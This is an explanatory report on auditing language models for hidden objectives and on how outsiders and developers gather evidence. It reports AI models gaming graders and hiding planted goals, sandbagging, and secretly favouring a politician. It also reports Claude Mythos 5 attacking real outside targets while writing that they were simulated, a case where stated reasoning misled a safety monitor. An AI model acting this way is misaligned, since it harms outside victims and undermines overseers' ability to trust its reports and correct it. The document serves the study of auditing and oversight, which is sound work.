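The institute was also the first to report Claude Mythos 5's actions against outsiders, which occurred in 9 of its 43 test runs. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) appeared in October, 11 weeks after the institute's report.

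### Auditors hunting for planted objectives

A hidden objective is harder for outsiders to detect because they may not know which situation brings it out. Researchers study this by planting an objective in a model and asking people who haven't been told what it is to find it.

*Auditing language models for hidden objectives* (Marks, Treutlein and colleagues, 2025) describes the best-known experiment of this kind. The researchers taught a model about supposed errors in reward models, the automated graders that developers use in training, and then trained it to exploit some of those errors. One supposed error was a preference for recipes that contain chocolate, so the model put chocolate in dishes where it didn't belong. Its hidden objective was to do whatever it believed the graders would like, including things that training had never rewarded. The researchers also trained it not to admit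 that it had this objective.

Four teams then investigated the model. Three had its weights and training data, and all three found the objective. The fourth could only send it prompts and did not find it. Four teams are too few to rule out skill or luck as the explanation. But the result supports the second premise, that the developer holds most of the telling evidence. It also weakens the third, because the successful teams had not trained the model and needed the developer's evidence but not the help of its staff.

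A larger follow-up makes the second premise look less secure. In *AuditBench*, Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) built 56 models, each with one of 14 hidden behaviours. One behaviour was passing off stored answers to coding tests as complete solutions, and another was slightly favouring Russia's interests in policy discussions. An AI investigator, Claude Haiku 4.5, examined each model 16 times with each set of tools and could make ten guesses per attempt.

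With ordinary chat alone, the investigator found the behaviour in 35.5% of attempts. The best tool raised this to 58.0% without looking inside the model. It generated many varied openings for the model to continue as plain text, outside the usual chat format. Tools that read or altered the model's internals helped with some models but made the investigator slightly worse with others. Success also depended heavily on how the researchers had trained the model, averaging 51.3% across all the tools for the easiest group and 22.2% for the hardest.

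One hidden behaviour was to give only positive feedback to people from Anthropic and behave normally with everyone else. The investigator rarely discovered this by chatting, because it had no reason to pretend to work at Anthropic. When it used a tool that made the model write the user's side of the conversation, the output included users who said they were from Anthropic. The investigator followed this up and identified the behaviour in 15 of 16 attempts on one version of the model and 14 of 16 on another.

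The investigator, Claude Haiku 4.5, sometimes had good evidence and still guessed wrong. One model had stored answers to coding tests, and a tool that reads a model's internals picked out the input and output formats of programming competitions, which was a strong hint. The investigator kept asking general questions about puzzles and code, and missed it. A person or a more capable model might have done better. But Sheshadri and colleagues acknowledge that planted behaviours may be easier to find than misalignment that emerges by itself.

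The secret political loyalty was much harder to find with prompts. Lamerton and Roger varied how much their auditors knew. When the auditors didn't know which politician the model favoured, none of the five prompting methods found the loyalty in any model, even if the auditors knew what kind of user would trigger it. When they did know the politician, the success rate ranged from zero to 17%, depending on the method and the model.

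Searching the training data worked better. An AI monitor rated 100 conversations from each training set. When one conversation in eight was planted, five of the seven it rated most alarming were planted ones. When only about 3% were planted, one of the three it rated most alarming was. These samples are small, and the researchers warn that a more sophisticated attacker might disguise the data. But one suspicious conversation is enough to start an investigation, and it gives the auditor the politician's name, which the prompting methods lacked.

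Auditors may also need to detect sandbagging, where a model deliberately underperforms. *Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (Sheshadri et al., 2025) reports that access to prompts alone was not enough to detect it. Detection also takes time, and in a practice round with only minimal attempts at concealment, the auditing team had 40 person-hours for five models.

### What outsiders can get, and on whose terms

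The third premise holds for some kinds of evidence and not for others.

| Evidence | Open-weight model | Closed model |
|---|---|---|
| Rates over many test runs | Anyone with enough computing power | Anyone who can pay for access |
| Full reasoning | Anyone who runs the model | The developer, and outsiders if the developer shows it |
| Internals | Anyone who downloads the model | The developer, and auditors it admits |
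| Training data | Usually only the developer | The developer, and auditors it admits |
| Other customers' transcripts | Each deployer has its own | Usually the developer, unless a contract prevents it |

An open-weight model, which anyone can download, gives outsiders most of what the successful teams in the 2025 experiment had, but usually not the training data, which was the best evidence of the secret loyalty. A hospital that downloads one can examine it more closely than a closed model, but still may not be able to find out what somebody trained into it.

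Developers of closed models can share evidence without publishing it. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* describes a pilot in which Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI let the evaluation group assess the risk of misalignment in agents they used internally.

Two later reviews of Anthropic's August risk report had very different terms. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) had access only to the internal version of the report for their October review, *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*. Anthropic could veto publication or redact any part, although it redacted nothing. Anthropic gave METR extensive non-public data for its November review, *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026). Anthropic could redact only non-public information, and METR could tell readers if Anthropic had redacted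 anything.

In the November review, METR agreed that catastrophic risk from the models of mid-July was low, but thought those models might already have crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold. Although the review concerned AI that speeds up AI research, not hidden objectives, it shows that outsiders with enough evidence can reach a different judgment from the developer's.

### Whether developers find it

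Having the evidence doesn't guarantee that a developer will see the problem. Anthropic has had both successes and failures.

Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) reports that in February, during the training of Claude Mythos Preview, staff noticed the model writing notes to "the reviewer" in its code, even on tasks where nobody had mentioned a reviewer. It was also adding excessive disclaimers to exploit a reward meant to encourage honesty. A user might have found the notes slightly odd, but Anthropic could recognise them as a sign that the model was trying to please a grader. It went back three days in training to a version without the habit.

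In April Anthropic froze changes to its training tasks for about a month and flagged more than 10% of the tasks for problems, including opportunities to cheat. But its human reviewers had wrongly dismissed some automated warnings, so flawed tasks stayed in use longer than they should have. Anthropic also found that it had accidentally trained on the chain of thought in some runs. Developers try to avoid this because it can teach a model to hide its real reasoning, which would make one of their own best sources of evidence less reliable.

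Another warning came during the training of Claude Mythos 5, when Anthropic compared two versions of the model. Only one had trained on tasks that teach a model to accept failure when it meets a legitimate obstacle. The other did slightly worse on alignment tests, but the gap was within the variation Anthropic had seen before. Employees found this second version much more usable, just as people had liked OpenAI's flattering update, so Anthropic released it. Anthropic now thinks that leaving out those tasks was a mistake and probably contributed to the model's unusual misalignment.

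Anthropic's audits before release did not reveal misalignment as severe as that seen in the break-ins of 2026. The audits had never included a cybersecurity exercise that had no permitted solution and gave mixed signs of whether it was real or simulated. Once Anthropic knew what to test for, it could easily produce the behaviour. In a simulated exercise built after the incidents, Claude Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action in 82% of runs, compared with 31% for Claude Opus 5 and 33% for Claude Mythos 5.1. The exercise was designed to provoke such actions, so these rates are weak evidence of how the models behave in ordinary use.

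### Reading a model's reasoning

Even with a complete transcript, Anthropic at first misread what had happened. In July it reported that Claude had apparently attacked real targets because it believed they were part of a simulation, as it had repeatedly written. In September Anthropic concluded that Claude's reasoning was biased towards that belief, and that Anthropic should not have made such strong claims based only on what the model wrote.

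The revision was based on experiments that required access to the model as well as the transcript. Staff took the responses that Claude Mythos 5 had received from other systems during the incident and showed them, one at a time, to fresh copies of the model. The copies judged 79% of the responses to be likely signs of a real system. While working on its task during the incident, the model had clearly identified such signs in about 1% of its steps.

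Staff also stopped the transcript at various points and asked the model whether it might be doing real harm. It acknowledged this possibility 13% of the time, and 27% when told that the operators would not read its answer. When staff edited the transcript to add signs that the internet was real, the model mentioned the possibility more often but mostly carried on. It stopped uploading the package by its original route only when told unambiguously that it was on the real internet.

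These results suggest that the model's stated belief was a poor guide to why it acted. They don't show that it was lying, and Anthropic found no evidence that the model knew its reasoning was misleading. Tools that read its internals gave only weak evidence that what it wrote differed from what it represented internally. Anthropic's researchers sometimes disagreed about what the evidence meant.

This reasoning misled the monitor, which flagged far more of the incident when staff removed the reasoning and left only the actions and their results. A deployer or an affected organisation usually sees only actions, so it might have judged this case better than a monitor with access to everything. In another incident the reasoning helped, because the monitor would probably have missed the harm if the model had not written about it. The live monitors that Anthropic built after the incidents reliably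 caught all three incidents it tested them on.

Anthropic has published the Mythos 5 transcript, so outsiders can check the company's interpretation of the reasoning. They can't repeat the experiments without access to the model.

### How much a clean audit is worth

Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026) claims that severe misalignment affecting a model's behaviour across most situations would very likely have been noticed in the models it covers. In October, METR's reviewers agreed, as a best guess, that the overall risk of catastrophe from misalignment was low. But their main reason was that the models had limited capabilities, not that Anthropic's safeguards or alignment training were good enough.

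Jurkovic and colleagues called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment", and were not confident that its methods would have detected a higher risk. After seeing examples that Anthropic had left out of the public version, they thought its monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested. Someone who read only the public version could not have reached that conclusion. The reviewers had no model or transcripts to examine, so they were criticizing Anthropic's evidence. They did not find a hidden objective that Anthropic had missed.

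The risk report itself lists one reason for doubt, which is that evaluation awareness may be more common than Anthropic believes. Evaluation awareness is a model's recognition that it may be under test, and it can change how the model behaves. The UK AI Security Institute reported in *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (December 2026) that in 96% of cases in one alignment test, a pre-release version of Claude Mythos 5.2 considered whether it was being tested.

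A model can consider the possibility that it is being tested without believing it, and the figure doesn't show that the model behaved better as a result. But testers are left with few cases without suspicion to use for comparison. Suppose they run 1,000 cases, and the model suspects a test in 960 of them. If it behaves well in the other 40, the rule of three excludes only rates of bad behaviour above 3/40, or 7.5%, when the model isn't suspicious. Those 40 cases may also be unusual, since the model didn't suspect a test in them.

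A model that suspects it is being tested might behave either better or worse than it would in real use. Claude Mythos 5 did more harm when it concluded that its surroundings were fake, and Anthropic thinks that training largely in simulations may incline models to assume they are in one whenever they are unsure.

Outside testers such as Gray Swan have the same difficulty as developers because their scenarios are also tests. Users and deployers see the model doing real work, which is one reason Shaffer Shane and colleagues give for collecting users' posts. A deployer that kept its agents' logs and checked a random sample against the finished work would have evidence that no pre-release audit can provide. That evidence would concern real actions, such as deleting files, even if the model treated the work as a possible test.
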